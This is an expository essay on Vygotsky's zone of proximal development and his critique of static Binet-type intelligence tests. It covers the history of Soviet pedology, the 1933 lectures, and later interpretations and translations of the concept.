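# Vygotsky's actual and potential levels of development, and his case against static intelligence tests

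## Intelligence tests around 1930 and Vygotsky's terms

Two children take the same intelligence test, each working alone, and get the same score. An examiner then helps both with the harder tasks, and one child gets much further than the other.

Lev Vygotsky (1896–1934), a Soviet psychologist, argued in the early 1930s that schools should pay more attention to how a child performs with help than to how the child performs alone. He thought an ordinary intelligence test records only the abilities a child has already finished developing, while the tasks the child can manage with help give some idea of what will develop next. He called the gap between these two performances the zone of proximal development, now one of the best-known phrases in educational psychology. The idea began as a proposal about testing, and it is easiest to understand alongside the tests schools used at the time and the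 decisions they based on the scores.

### How a Binet-type test worked

The usual intelligence test was modelled on one that the French psychologist Alfred Binet had devised early in the century. An examiner gave the child a series of tasks of varying difficulty, each typical of what children of a certain age can do, and the child had to solve them alone. Vygotsky (2011), in *The Dynamics of the Schoolchild's Mental Development*, a 1933 lecture translated by Alex Kozulin, said that testers did not take a solution as a sign of the child's intelligence if the examiner asked a leading question or demonstrated the method, if another child joined in, or if a teacher began the solution and the child completed it. Psychologists now call a test that rules out such help a static test.

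The result was a mental age, the age whose typical tasks the child could solve without help. A child who solved the tasks for six-year-olds and failed at anything harder had a mental age of six, whatever the child's real age. Since a mental age of six is ordinary in a first-grader and worrying in a ten-year-old, testers compared it with the child's age in years:

IQ = (mental age ÷ age in years) × 100

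An eight-year-old with a mental age of eight therefore has an IQ of 100. With a mental age of six the same child has an IQ of 75, and with a mental age of twelve an IQ of 150. Because the IQ is a ratio, a lag of the same length counts for less as children grow: two years behind means 75 at the age of eight but 83 at the age of twelve. (Modern tests compute IQ differently, from a child's standing among others of the same age.)

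### What schools did with the scores

Schools used the result first of all to decide whether a child was ready to start. This practice rested on a theory that Vygotsky attributed to Binet and to Ernst Meumann, a German pioneer of experimental research on education. According to this theory, teaching can use only mental functions that have already matured, so a school that starts too early wastes its effort, and the researcher's job is to find the lowest age at which each subject can be taught. Vygotsky compared the procedure to hiring. An employer lists the qualities a trade requires and tests applicants for them, and he said schools were choosing children for the "profession of schoolchild" in the same way.

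The score was also used to predict how well each child would do once admitted. For his lecture Vygotsky sorted school entrants into three groups, with IQs above 110, between 90 and 110, and between 70 and 90. Russian children then started school at eight, and at that age an IQ between 90 and 110 meant a mental age between about seven years two months and eight years ten months. Educators everywhere, he said, expected the top group to do best and the bottom group worst. He accepted that IQ and school achievement correlate strongly, but he disputed what people concluded about a child's further development.

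Children whose development lagged too far behind for an ordinary school went to special institutions. Staff there ranked them again, expecting the less retarded children (the term used at the time) to learn more than the others.

In Soviet schools, specialists called pedologists did much of this work. The fullest short list of their duties comes from the Central Committee of the Communist Party (1936), which abolished their profession. In *On the Pedological Distortions in the System of the People's Commissariats of Education*, the committee complained that the education ministries had given pedologists the most important functions in running schools, including making up classes, diagnosing why pupils were failing, choosing occupations for school leavers and removing failing pupils. The decree is hostile and political, but its list agrees with Vygotsky's own account. Speaking to specialists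 two and a half years earlier, he named selection for special schools and the composition of classes among the practical problems that better diagnosis should help to solve, since an error in the forecast could put a child in the wrong class or school.

### Vygotsky's place in pedology

Pedology was the science of child development, the Soviet counterpart of the American child study movement. Vygotsky wanted it to combine medicine, psychology, education and the study of disabled children, and to apply their findings to each period of childhood. Most of his colleagues took a narrower approach. Van der Veer writes in the short biography *Leo Semyonovitch Vygotsky* that most Russian pedologists relied so heavily and uncritically on mass IQ testing that one can partly sympathise with the government's growing dissatisfaction. The state had earlier encouraged them. Leopoldoff (2014), who studied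 a case of Soviet intelligence testing from the mid-1920s, found enthusiastic scholars with institutional support for their surveys, and a complete reversal ten years later.

Vygotsky criticised the tests as a member of this profession. His contemporaries knew him as a pedologist, though people now remember him as a developmental psychologist. He began as a literary critic and schoolteacher in the city of Gomel, and moved to Moscow after his lectures at a congress in January 1924 won him a post at the Institute of Experimental Psychology. By the early 1930s he held chairs of pedology at two Moscow institutes, helped to edit the field's journal and lectured in Leningrad.

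Vygotsky objected to intelligence tests before he named the zone of proximal development. In *The Encoding of Distance*, a history of the concept, Valsiner and van der Veer (1993) cite a 1931 manuscript in which he criticized measuring intelligence by functions that have already finished developing. His collaborator Alexander Zaporozhets had complained in 1930 that IQ methods did not account for a child's further intellectual growth. Vygotsky added the term in 1933, and Valsiner and van der Veer think he used it largely as a rhetorical device in his disputes with other pedologists. That would explain why he presented the zone to testers, who thought in mental ages, as the difference between two mental ages.

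### The two levels and the zone

The actual level of development is what a child can do without help. Vygotsky equated it with mental age, so an ordinary Binet-type test was enough to measure it. But he disliked the older term "mental age" and told his audience that pedologists were abandoning it because it did not reflect mental development.

The potential level of development (the "possible" level in Kozulin's translation) is what the same child can do under an adult's guidance or together with more capable children. An ordinary test ends when the child fails the harder tasks. To find the potential level, the examiner then offers help with those tasks and notes the most advanced age whose tasks the child can solve with help. Vygotsky did not prescribe any one kind of help. He said that some researchers demonstrated a complete solution and asked the child to repeat it, others began a solution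 for the child to continue, and others asked leading questions. A child might well reach a higher level after a full demonstration than after a question or two, so the potential level is less precisely defined than the actual level, which everyone agreed to measure without help.

The zone of proximal development is the distance between the two levels:

zone = potential level − actual level

Both levels are mental ages, so the zone is measured in years. The IQ formula uses the child's real age, but the zone's calculation does not. The arithmetic does not tie the zone to IQ, and Vygotsky said that a child may have a high IQ and a small zone, or a low IQ and a large one. The Russian adjective translated as "proximal" means "nearest" or "next", so the phrase refers to the development that comes next, though translators still disagree about how best to render it.

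Measuring the zone is useful only if it differs from child to child. Vygotsky reported an objection from a co-worker of Wolfgang Köhler, the psychologist known for his experiments on problem-solving in apes. The co-worker held that help raises a child's performance by an amount that depends only on the child's mental age. If children with a mental age of eight could always do the tasks for ten-year-olds under guidance, an examiner could work out the potential level from the ordinary score. Vygotsky agreed that there would then be no reason to assess it in individual children, but he replied that children of the same mental age gain different amounts from help. He illustrated this with a pair of pupils much like the two at the start of this section.

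As van der Veer describes Vygotsky's proposal, every child would routinely take an intelligence test at least twice. The child would work alone in the first session, as usual, and could ask an adult for help in the second. Vygotsky was therefore proposing to keep the Binet-type test and add a second session to it. His objection to static tests was that they stopped after the first.

### The lectures of 1933 and their later history

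Vygotsky never wrote a full treatment of the zone. The surviving sources are mostly lecture transcripts and notes, many of them repetitive, from the last fifteen months of his life. The earliest documented use that Valsiner and van der Veer could find is in a lecture of 17 March 1933 at the Epshtein Institute of Experimental Defectology in Moscow ("defectology" was the Soviet name for the study of disabled children). In it he said that research had led pedologists to look for at least a double level of development, and he acknowledged a debt to Meumann, whose theory of school readiness he would criticise in December. Zaretsky (2021), in *One More Time on the Zone of Proximal Development*, prefers 23 March 1933. He holds that in a talk that day Vygotsky first formulated the concept, rather than using the phrase merely as a metaphor. Valsiner and van der Veer doubt that anyone will ever establish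 the first use.

The main lecture, which contains the definitions above, cannot date from 1931, although the Marxists Internet Archive, an online library, gives that year. *Work List* (2009), a bibliography of Vygotsky's writings, records it as a report to the department of defectology at the Bubnov Pedagogical Institute on 23 December 1933, and Zaretsky (2024), in *Zone of Proximal Development*, gives the same place and day. A date of 1931 would also put a full account of the zone about two years before any other documented mention of it.

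Vygotsky died in June 1934, six months after giving the lecture. It appeared in print in 1935 in a posthumous collection, *Umstvennoye razvitiye detey v protsesse obucheniya* ("Mental development of children in the learning process"), edited by Leonid Zankov, Zhozefina Shif and Daniil Elkonin. The 136-page book contains articles and transcripts of talks, including those of 17 March and 23 December. The most famous definition in the literature on the zone is therefore a transcript of Vygotsky's spoken words, and he did not oversee its publication. Zaretsky (2021) leaves open whether the wording is Vygotsky's own or that of the associates who prepared the book, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single word.

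The book had little time to find readers in the Soviet Union. On 4 July 1936 the Central Committee issued a decree against pedology, ending its status as an official science. According to Ewing's history of the decree, *Restoring Teachers to Their Rights*, one of the charges was that pedologists had classed vast numbers of children as unfit or retarded. Vygotsky had argued for a finer diagnosis of such children, but this did not help his reputation. *Vygotsky's Pedological Distortions* (Rudneva, 1937), a pamphlet that opens by citing the decree, named him as one of the "pillars" of pedology and dismissed his school's research on children as "stupid, absurd tests and questionnaires". The ban on pedology extended to his writings, and his articles and books were not reprinted for decades.

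*Thinking and Speech*, the book Vygotsky was finishing when he died, was republished in Russian in 1956 and appeared in English in 1962 as *Thought and Language*. A 1963 collection introduced English readers to the phrase "zone of potential development". "Proximal" became common through *Mind in Society* (1978), which American editors compiled from Vygotsky's papers and which Zaretsky (2021) calls the most frequently cited book of its school in the West. It includes the definition from the December lecture but heavily abridges the 1935 collection. Kozulin's 2011 translation presents the lecture at length, including the comparisons between groups of schoolchildren on which Vygotsky based his claim that the zone matters more than the IQ.

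## Why unaided performance shows only finished development

Vygotsky expected help to matter before he compared any groups, because of an argument about what a child's unaided work can reveal. He made this argument in the December lecture and, with different examples, in several other texts. He directed it against a theory of development that he thought most psychologists accepted.

### The theory he opposed

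Vygotsky attributed to Binet and Meumann the theory that mental functions have to mature before teaching can use them. Chapter 6 of *Thinking and Speech* uses writing as an example. In this theory, lessons can begin once the child can remember the letters of the alphabet, pay attention for a while to something dull, and understand how written signs stand for sounds. Vygotsky compared the relationship between development and teaching to production and consumption, with development producing the abilities and teaching consuming them. Learning to write would change nothing else in the child.

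Someone who believes this has good reason to screen school entrants the way an employer screens applicants, and to keep help out of the test. The examiner wants to know whether the child's own functions have matured, and a leading question might produce an answer they could not have reached. Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist, tried to keep out even what the child had learned earlier. Vygotsky (2017), in *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age*, an essay translated by Stanley Mitchell, describes Piaget asking a five-year-old why the sun does not fall down. The child cannot have a ready answer, so any reply should come from the child's own thinking. Vygotsky thought Piaget had carried a common assumption to its absurd conclusion.

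Vygotsky (1934) accepted part of the theory, agreeing in *The Problem of Age* that nobody can teach a four-month-old to speak or a two-year-old to read and write. But he thought the comparison with hiring was wrong, and in the essay on teaching he wrote that a child's school work "is not a profession". Teachers work on what pupils cannot yet do, so it is odd to choose pupils the way an employer chooses workers, by testing what they can already do.

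### Starting too late

Vygotsky's main counter-example to the idea that teaching needs only mature functions is the child who starts learning something late. He argued in the lecture that, if the idea were right, a three-year-old should learn to talk more easily than a child of eighteen months, because the three-year-old has better memory and attention. But he said that a child who starts at three finds it harder and learns less well. He made the same point about languages. A child of eighteen months can learn two or three at once without them interfering with each other, while an eight-year-old who studies a foreign language at school has more trouble and learns less. *The Problem of Age* gives the further example of a child who begins to read and write at twelve.

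Vygotsky concluded that every subject has an optimal period for teaching, with an upper threshold as well as a lower one. He compared it to body temperature, which becomes dangerous as it moves above or below 37 °C. He explained that teaching works mainly on functions that are still maturing. By the age of three, the functions a child needs for speech are well advanced, and the best time for teaching it has passed.

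Vygotsky's examples are weaker than he made them sound. The old theory holds that teaching can start too early, which does not imply that it gets easier the longer one waits. A late start could be a disadvantage even if Binet and Meumann were right about the minimum. In the lecture, Vygotsky introduced the late talkers as mentally retarded children whose functions mature late, and whatever delayed their speech might also make it hard for them to learn. The language comparison is uneven too, because the toddler hears the mother tongue all day while the eight-year-old has a few lessons a week. Vygotsky also mentioned studies in which children learned written language more easily at five or six than at eight or nine, but he himself called them "rather tendentious" because they came from one particular movement in education.

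His remarks on writing are a stronger objection to the theory. Writing requires deliberate control and abstraction, which, according to *Thinking and Speech*, children have not yet developed when they start school. On the old theory, schools would have to wait for these abilities before teaching writing. But schools teach it without waiting, children learn it, and Vygotsky held that the lessons themselves bring on the missing abilities.

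Vygotsky's clearest example of the harm that could come from relying on unaided performance is the teaching in special schools. In *The interaction between learning and development*, a chapter of *Mind in Society*, he says that studies had found the pupils of these schools poor at abstract thinking, so the schools taught them entirely through concrete objects and demonstrations. The studies had described the pupils correctly, but the teaching accustomed them to concrete thinking and suppressed what little abstract thought they had. Vygotsky gives no figures for this effect.

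### The argument in steps

Vygotsky never numbered the steps of his argument, but the texts agree closely enough to put it this way:

1. A child's mental functions mature at different times, so at any moment some have finished maturing and others are still on the way.
2. The tasks a child can do without help show which functions have finished maturing.
3. Children who do equally well alone can differ in how far help takes them.
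4. Help cannot take a child to just any task, because people can imitate only what they partly understand.
5. A task that a child can do only with help therefore draws on functions that are still maturing.
6. The maturing functions are the ones that will develop next, and teaching depends on them.

A test taken without help shows only finished development, and two children with the same score may have quite different development ahead of them.

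In the lecture, Vygotsky called the finished functions the "fruits" of development and the maturing ones its buds or flowers. He wrote in *The Problem of Age* that a gardener who counts only the ripe fruit does not know the state of the orchard. He still regarded finding the actual level as the first task of any diagnosis.

### Whether unaided success shows a finished function

Vygotsky hardly defended the second step, which looks like the safest. He told his audience that even the most naive person would say that the tasks a child solves alone show which functions have matured. The psychologist Seth Chaiklin says Vygotsky assumed this without examining it. A child may pass an item through a lucky guess, or by following a routine learned the week before without being able to explain it.

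Vygotsky's own view of schooling gives another reason to doubt that unaided performance shows only finished development. In the essay on teaching, he argues that development only begins when a child masters addition or learns the meaning of a word such as "revolution", and he criticises the traditional belief that it is more or less complete by then. Yet a child who adds correctly without help on a Binet-type test gets credit for functions that have finished maturing. Both claims could hold if addition is separate from the general functions it relies on, such as memory and attention, which might be mature while the child's understanding of addition is still growing. But the examiner sees only which tasks the child solved, and cannot tell from this which functions have finished maturing.

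It is easier to defend the weaker claim that unaided success shows a child's functions are developed enough for that task. The ordinary test is still incomplete under this claim if children also have abilities that work only with support, but it no longer follows that everything a child can do alone reflects finished development. A child who has just begun to add may still have much development ahead in that skill, and measuring the zone of proximal development will miss it because the examiner helps only with tasks the child fails.

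### Two children with a mental age of eight

In the lecture, both children are ten years old and have a mental age of eight. With help, the first can solve tasks up to the twelve-year-old level, and the second only up to the nine-year-old level.

| | First child | Second child |
|---|---|---|
| Age in years | 10 | 10 |
| Actual level (mental age) | 8 | 8 |
| IQ | 80 | 80 |
| Potential level | 12 | 9 |
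| Zone of proximal development | 4 years | 1 year |

Vygotsky compared two children who both had an IQ of 80 on an ordinary test. That score put them in the lowest of his three groups of school entrants, and a school would expect little of either. With help, however, one child worked two years above his or her real age, while the other was still a year below it. Vygotsky said that the two were not intellectually equal and would do differently at school.

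*The Problem of Age* contains Vygotsky's fullest list of the kinds of help. The examiner may explain the principle of the solution or analyse the problem for the child, as well as use demonstrations, half-finished solutions, leading questions and work with a more advanced child.

Vygotsky told his audience that he had studied these two children, and called them the simplest case from his research. Elsewhere he introduces the pair with "let us assume" or "imagine", and the figures change. In *The Problem of Age* both children are eight years old. In the essay on teaching they have a mental age of seven, and with help they reach nine and seven and a half. Later in the lecture itself, two eight-year-olds reach ten and nine. It is safer to read the pair as an illustration of what an ordinary test would miss if such children exist. The evidence that they do, and that they go on to develop differently,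 has to come from other sources, chiefly his school data.

The arithmetic is also less precise than it looks. In *The Problem of Age*, Vygotsky says that one child went four times further than the other in terms of maturing processes. That would be true only if every year of mental age represented the same amount of development, but the step from the tasks for eight-year-olds to those for nine-year-olds may well be larger than the step from eleven to twelve.

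### Imitation and understanding

Testers of the time objected that a child who is shown what to do just copies the examiner, and since anyone can copy anything, the result reveals nothing about the child's mind. Vygotsky thought psychologists had ignored assisted performance for so long because they believed this, and his whole argument depends on his reply to it.

He replied that people cannot copy whatever they like, because a demonstration helps only a learner who already understands part of the task. *Thinking and Speech* gives three examples, with Vygotsky himself as the learner. If he cannot play chess, he will not be able to play a match even if a master shows him how. If he knows arithmetic and gets stuck on a hard problem, a demonstration will lead him straight to the solution. But if he knows no higher mathematics, watching someone solve a differential equation will not advance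 his thinking at all.

Vygotsky thought the behaviour of children under test confirmed that copying requires understanding. If it did not, the two children with a mental age of eight would both have done all the remaining tasks with equal ease. He said that children who get help manage the tasks just beyond their own level fairly easily, find later ones increasingly hard, and finally reach some that they cannot do even with help. Some children reach this limit earlier than others.

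Chess is a convenient example for Vygotsky because a player has to answer whatever the opponent does, so a beginner who has memorised a few moves will soon run out of them. But many test items have a fixed answer. A child who watches an examiner arrange blocks in a pattern may be able to copy it without seeing how the pattern works, and asking a child to repeat a complete demonstration was one of the methods Vygotsky listed.

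Vygotsky knew that mechanical copying happens, but in *The Problem of Age* he uses "imitation" only for intellectual activity that the child understands. He then extends the word to everything a child can do with direction, cooperation or leading questions but cannot do alone. This definition makes it trivially true that people imitate only what they partly understand. The examiner still has to find out whether a particular child understood the solution or just copied it.

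Studies of animals offered a way to tell whether a child has understood a solution or only learned it by training. According to *Thinking and Speech*, an animal that grasps a solution learns it suddenly and for good, and its errors drop from a hundred per cent to zero. An animal that learns by training improves slowly, through trial and error and many repetitions. An examiner could look for the same sudden, lasting drop in errors in children by giving them a new problem of the same kind without help. Vygotsky's account of the two children doesn't include this check.

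### Köhler's apes

Vygotsky's main scientific support for the point about imitation was Köhler's work with chimpanzees. Köhler wanted to know whether his apes had worked out how to use sticks and other tools themselves or had merely seen someone do it. One of them, according to Vygotsky, had arrived by ship and had watched the sailors scrub the deck with brooms and use poles to pull things down from high places. Köhler therefore tested what the apes could imitate. On Vygotsky's account, they could meaningfully imitate only actions of the same type and difficulty as those they could carry out alone. They could not imitate harder actions, just as Vygotsky could not imitate the solution to the differential equation.

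This result contradicted the belief that imitation requires no intelligence. An ape that could imitate an intelligent action could also perform an action of that kind by itself under suitable conditions, so its imitation was good evidence of its own ability.

Vygotsky then argued that children, unlike apes, can do more with a helper than they can alone. In his terms, an ape's actual and potential levels are the same, so it has no zone of proximal development. People can train it to ride a bicycle, but they cannot teach it to solve harder problems for itself. He cited the American psychologist Robert Yerkes, who had tried and failed to teach young apes human speech. Vygotsky attributed the difference to the social nature of human learning, in which children grow into the mental life of the people around them.

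Köhler's experiments with apes support less of Vygotsky's argument than his frequent use of them suggests. They are evidence that imitation has limits. But Vygotsky also needs to show that children can imitate tasks they cannot yet do alone, and that these tasks reveal which abilities are maturing. Köhler's results cannot establish this, because on Vygotsky's own account apes can imitate only what they can already do alone.

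Vygotsky claimed that only humans have a zone of proximal development. If an ape learned from a demonstration to solve a kind of problem it could never solve alone, it would have a zone in his sense, and the contrast between apes and children would disappear. His case for giving children help in a test would still hold, because it depends on what children do.

### From successful help to a maturing function

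The fifth step is the hardest to justify. Suppose a child cannot find a third of twelve. The examiner says that a third means dividing by three, and the child answers "four". The child may have a weak grasp of fractions that the hint was enough to support. Or the child may have been able to divide well but never heard the word "third", so the hint supplied a missing fact and the rest of the work drew on an ability that had already matured. The child might also have misheard the question or lost concentration.

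These other explanations support Vygotsky's complaint that the ordinary test is incomplete, since they too imply that it understated the child's ability. But they are awkward for him because the ability it missed would be finished development. The helped session would then be a better measure of what he called the child's "yesterday", and would have no special connection with "tomorrow".

Vygotsky had a theoretical reason for preferring his own explanation, since he held that every higher mental function appears twice, first as something people do together and later as something a person does alone. Children talk with others before they use inner speech to think, and they argue with each other before they learn to check their own reasoning. If development generally takes this course, doing a task with an adult could be an early stage of doing it alone. In *The Problem of Age*, Vygotsky says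 that testing a child in cooperation lets a psychologist directly study what determines the next stage of mental growth.

Even if Vygotsky was right about speech and reasoning, which children develop over years, the same need not hold for a single test item. He also said that some things learned with help, such as typing and riding a bicycle, leave the mind much as it was, unlike learning to write. A child who solves a puzzle after a demonstration may have learned something more like typing, and the score will not show which kind of learning took place.

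Vygotsky cited a study by the American psychologist Dorothea McCarthy as evidence. In his summary, children of three to five could do some things only under guidance or in a group, and children of five to seven could mostly do the same things alone. He took this to show that a child will do alone tomorrow what they do with help today, as long as the conditions of development stay the same.

The finding fits Vygotsky's theory, but it would also fit many others. Seven-year-olds can do a great deal that they could not do at four, including things they could not have done then even with help. A better test would compare tasks that a child fails alone but manages with help against tasks that the child fails either way. If Vygotsky was right, the child should master the first kind sooner. To show that the zone matters for individual children, researchers would have to follow children with the same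 mental age and see whether those who gained more from help went on to develop faster.

### Different kinds of help

The size of the zone could depend on the kind of help given, since a full demonstration leaves the child less to do than a leading question. Suppose a child with a mental age of eight can do tasks for nine-year-olds after leading questions, tasks for ten-year-olds after an explanation of the principle, and tasks for twelve-year-olds after a demonstration. The child's zone is then one, two or four years, depending on which help the examiner chose. The contrast between Vygotsky's two children could also arise this way, if one got demonstrations and the other got questions. He mentions that they worked with the same educator, but not that they received the same help.

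Vygotsky might have answered that the child's understanding sets the limit, whatever the method. *Thinking and Speech* speaks of a "definite, strictly lawful distance" between what a child does alone and what the child does with someone else. If there is such a distance, different methods should lead to the same potential level as long as the examiner gives enough help. It would be easy to test this by trying several methods on similar children, but Vygotsky reports no such comparison. He would also have needed a rule for deciding when an examiner has stopped helping and started doing the task for the child. Later researchers avoided part of the difficulty by giving every child the same hints in the same order.

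Vygotsky showed little interest in standardizing the procedure, probably because he wanted the examiner to work more like a doctor than someone taking measurements.

### The doctor and the cough

*The Problem of Age* compares the ordinary use of intelligence tests with medicine in the days when doctors could only name symptoms. A patient complained of a cough, and the doctor diagnosed a cough. Similarly, parents bring in a child who is forgetful, has little imagination and is developing poorly, and the psychologist finds a low IQ and mental retardation. Vygotsky objected that the family already knew this, and that the psychologist had only restated their complaint in scientific language, without explaining the trouble or offering a forecast or advice.

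Vygotsky was drawing on Arnold Gesell, an American specialist in child development, who distinguished measuring a symptom from diagnosing the process that produces it. Vygotsky regarded mental age as a symptom. He thought a psychologist could explain it only by studying the child's development, including the functions that were still maturing.

Vygotsky overstated the case when he wrote that a psychologist who reports a low IQ "predicts nothing". In the December lecture he accepted that IQ and school achievement are closely related, so the score does support some forecast, even if it explains little. The zone of proximal development also explains little when an examiner reports it as a number. A zone of "four years" is a second measurement, and by itself it doesn't show what caused the result, which function is maturing, or why this child gains more from help than another child with the same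 score. To answer those questions, the examiner would have to record which kind of help worked on which task, and subtracting one mental age from another discards that information.

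## What the zone refers to and whether it can be observed

Psychologists disagree about whether the zone of proximal development is a number. Vygotsky explained it differently to different audiences, and later writers have built on different explanations. Anyone who wants to measure the zone therefore has to decide first what it is. Some of the scholars who know his texts best doubt that anyone can observe it directly.

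### Four readings

Valsiner and van der Veer find three uses of the term in Vygotsky's work. When he spoke to pedologists about testing, the zone was a difference score, the potential level minus the actual level. Later researchers who built hints into their tests adopted this use, the only one of the three that produces a number. In *Thinking and Speech* and some of the lectures, the zone is a more general contrast between what a child can do with others and what the child can do alone.

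The remaining use concerns play. In a 1933 lecture in Leningrad, Vygotsky said that play creates the zone, because a child at play is "a head above himself". For example, a four-year-old who cannot stand still when told to may manage it for several minutes while pretending to be a soldier on guard. No adult is helping, so the zone here cannot be the gain from an adult's help. Valsiner and van der Veer point out that Vygotsky had preschoolers in mind when he discussed play and schoolchildren when he discussed teaching. That removes the contradiction, but an examiner who only offers help with test items will still miss what a young child can do in a game.

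Gillen (2000), in *Versions of Vygotsky*, reports that in the texts available to her, Vygotsky discussed the zone directly in only two contexts, assessment and play. She doubts that the concept deserves its fame. She writes that it arguably means little more than a learning situation in which adults or more advanced children have a good influence on a child. If she is right, nearly every lesson involves a zone, and a tester has nothing specific to look for.

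Chaiklin gave the term a much narrower meaning in a 2003 essay. He started from Vygotsky's theory of age periods, in which calm stretches of childhood alternate with crises at birth and around the ages of one, three, seven, thirteen and seventeen. In each period some mental functions are central to development and others are marginal. Speech, for instance, is central in early childhood but marginal in infancy and in later periods. Chaiklin takes the zone to be the functions that have to mature in one period for the child to enter the next. These functions are the same for every child in a given society, but children differ in how far theirs have matured.

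Chaiklin's reading fits *The Problem of Age* best, while the difference score fits the December lecture. Zaretsky explains the mismatch by treating the lecture's definition as provisional. He thinks Vygotsky kept it simple for teachers and pedologists who were used to judging children by unaided work, and he notes that Vygotsky used the word "distance" in no other text on the zone. He also finds the word unclear. If the distance is between kinds of problem, the definition is about learning, not development. If it is between mental abilities, Vygotsky has not explained how to measure them.

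This plausibly explains why the lecture is so much cruder than the other texts. But Vygotsky's comparisons of schoolchildren in that lecture depend on the difference score, so anyone who prefers Chaiklin's reading has to explain why those comparisons are evidence about the zone.

### What Chaiklin's objections change for a tester

Chaiklin rejected the common reading of the zone as whatever a learner can do with the help of someone more expert. One of his objections is that this covers any skill, whereas Vygotsky was writing about the development of mental functions. If he is right, testers cannot choose tasks for convenience, because help with a puzzle is informative only if the puzzle draws on a function that is central at the child's age. Binet-type tests do not meet this condition, because testers chose the tasks for being typical of an age and not for their part in the next stage of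 development. A zone of "two years" on such a test could consist largely of gains that Chaiklin would not count.

Chaiklin also objects that the common reading focuses on the helper. Readers then assume that a better teacher produces a larger zone, and they concentrate on how to give good help. He thinks Vygotsky used help mainly to find out which functions were maturing. If a cleverer explanation gets a child through two more tasks, the tester cannot simply add them to the child's result, and has to ask what the child understood and contributed.

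Chaiklin also objects to treating potential as a property of the child, a kind of hidden talent that makes learning easy. A tester who accepts this objection should not describe someone as "a child with a large zone", as if the zone were a trait like height. The tester's report should name the functions that seem to be maturing and the age period they belong to, and it will go out of date as the child develops. Vygotsky is partly responsible for the habit Chaiklin criticises, since he sorted children into those with large zones and those with small ones.

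Other psychologists locate the zone outside the child. Valsiner and van der Veer report that the American psychologist Michael Cole placed it in the activity shared by people of unequal expertise. They also quote Nada Ignjatović-Savić, a psychologist in Belgrade, who argued in 1989 that a session with a skilled adult may give a poor forecast if the child spends most days with people who help in other ways or hardly at all. She therefore wanted testers to observe a representative sample of the people the child usually spends time with. This would change testing more than Chaiklin's objections require, because a single session with an unfamiliar examiner would no longer be enough.

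### Why scaffolding is a different idea

Teachers often use "scaffolding" and "the zone" almost interchangeably. The scaffolding metaphor comes from *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving*, a 1976 paper by David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross, and describes how a tutor helps a child through a task. Wood later explained that the tutor first lures the child into some relevant activity, however simple, then builds a "supporting structure" that holds in place whatever the child can manage. The tutor hands over parts of the task as the child masters them. Bruner linked this to Vygotsky in 1985, describing the tutor as a substitute for the child's conscious control until the child acquires it.

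Valsiner and van der Veer explain the difference between scaffolding and Vygotsky's zone with a task that consists of three actions, X, Y and Z. The child can do X and Z but not Y. In scaffolding, the tutor helps with Y so that the child can complete the task, and stops helping once the child's ability to do Y has matured. Teaching is therefore adapted to the child's development. Vygotsky thought good teaching went ahead of development and helped to bring on the missing ability, and the idea of scaffolding includes no explanation of how that could happen.

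Veresov (2017), in *ZBR and ZPD*, distinguishes scaffolding, which is about learning, from the zone, which is about development. He regrets that a mechanical metaphor has replaced Vygotsky's metaphor of buds and flowers. Poehner and Lantolf (2021), in *The ZPD, Second Language Learning, and the Transposition ~ Transformation Dialectic*, add that writers on scaffolding often pay little attention to how a teacher should decide what support to give or when to let learners try alone.

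Helping a child finish a task and helping a function mature may look identical in a classroom, since the same hint could do both. Valsiner and van der Veer accept this, but object that the theory of scaffolding does not deal with it. The difference matters more in a test, because a tutor can be satisfied when the task is finished, while a tester who has helped still does not know whether the child's ability to do the task is maturing or whether the help simply replaced it. The tester learns more when the child stops needing support, but by then the task belongs to the child's actual level.

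### "Potential" and "possible"

The editors of *Mind in Society* admitted taking "significant liberties" with the material. Gillen thinks the book made Vygotsky's spoken definition of the zone look like the announcement of an original theory by printing it as if it came from a finished paper. Kozulin's translation of the definition differs from the book's in several phrases.

| *Mind in Society* (1978) | Kozulin's translation (2011) |
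|---|---|
| "as determined by independent problem solving" | "determined with the help of independently solved tasks" |
| "the level of potential development" | "the level of possible development" |
| "more capable peers" | "more intelligent peers" |

Veresov considers "possible" closer to the Russian than "potential". Poehner and Lantolf take "potential" to suggest an aptitude that the child already has, and "possible" to suggest a glimpse of what the child might work towards. The choice affects how people understand a poor result. A low "potential" level sounds like a limit in the child, while a low "possible" level is easier to read as describing one occasion, when the child got no further with the help available and might have done better with a different kind of help.

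The translation "possible" therefore fits better with Chaiklin's view that potential is not a property of the child. But the choice of word cannot settle whether that view is right, because Vygotsky compares individual children by the size of their zones in either translation.

Veresov also objects to "determined by", because he thinks it implies that a child's level of development depends on the tasks. He compares the tasks to a map, which people can use to find their location but which does not affect where they are. He thinks the mistranslation encouraged critics who complain that the zone makes the learner passive and dependent on an adult.

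This seems too much to blame on one phrase. In English, "as determined by" usually means "as measured by", and Kozulin's version keeps the word "determined". Gillen found Van der Veer and Valsiner's 1991 translation of the definition from the Russian almost identical to the one in *Mind in Society*, except that it ends with "more intelligent partners".

Zaretsky objects that the Russian definition mentions only an adult's "guidance", although elsewhere in the same talk Vygotsky speaks of an adult's help and of collaboration with an adult. Zaretsky thinks the difference matters because a child who collaborates helps direct the work, while a child under guidance may just follow instructions. If he is right, an examiner who reads out hints to a silent child could find a lower potential level than one who lets the child ask questions and suggest what to try.

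### The paradox

However the zone is described, a tester who wants to find it has to detect functions that have not finished maturing. Valsiner and van der Veer argue that this leads to a "methodological paradox".

Suppose that a seven-year-old counts well but is only beginning to plan ahead. Both functions already exist. An examiner can observe the counting because it has reached a recognisable form, but on this account nobody can observe the planning directly until it does too. Vygotsky therefore gave children a new problem and some help, hoping to glimpse how their planning would develop.

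The examiner then sees a plan that the child made with help and takes it as a sign of what the child will later do alone. This turns a claim about something hidden in the present into a forecast. Researchers can check the forecast only by waiting to see whether the child comes to plan without help. Once the child does, the function is no longer maturing, so the zone they wanted to study has already passed.

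The difficulty is real, but calling it a paradox makes it seem more unusual than it is. Nobody observes a mature function directly either. An examiner infers from solved counting tasks that counting has matured. Doctors look for early signs of diseases that have not yet produced symptoms, and they trust a sign when enough earlier patients who had it went on to fall ill. A psychologist could check assisted performance in the same way, by following one group of children and using the results to interpret tests of the next. The argument is right, though, that the results of an assisted session cannot by themselves prove that they predict later development.

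Valsiner and van der Veer also object to what such a forecast assumes. Say a child can sort blocks by colour and shape together when an examiner helps, and the examiner predicts that the child will soon do it alone. This prediction treats development as the "mere transposition" of an ability from two people to one, with no change in the ability itself. Yet in Vygotsky's general theory, development creates something new. During a crisis the child loses some earlier achievements, and mental functions combine into a different structure. If so, the ability the child ends up with may differ from the one the examiner saw. The two critics conclude that Vygotsky should have admitted that assisted work cannot predict the child's next state.

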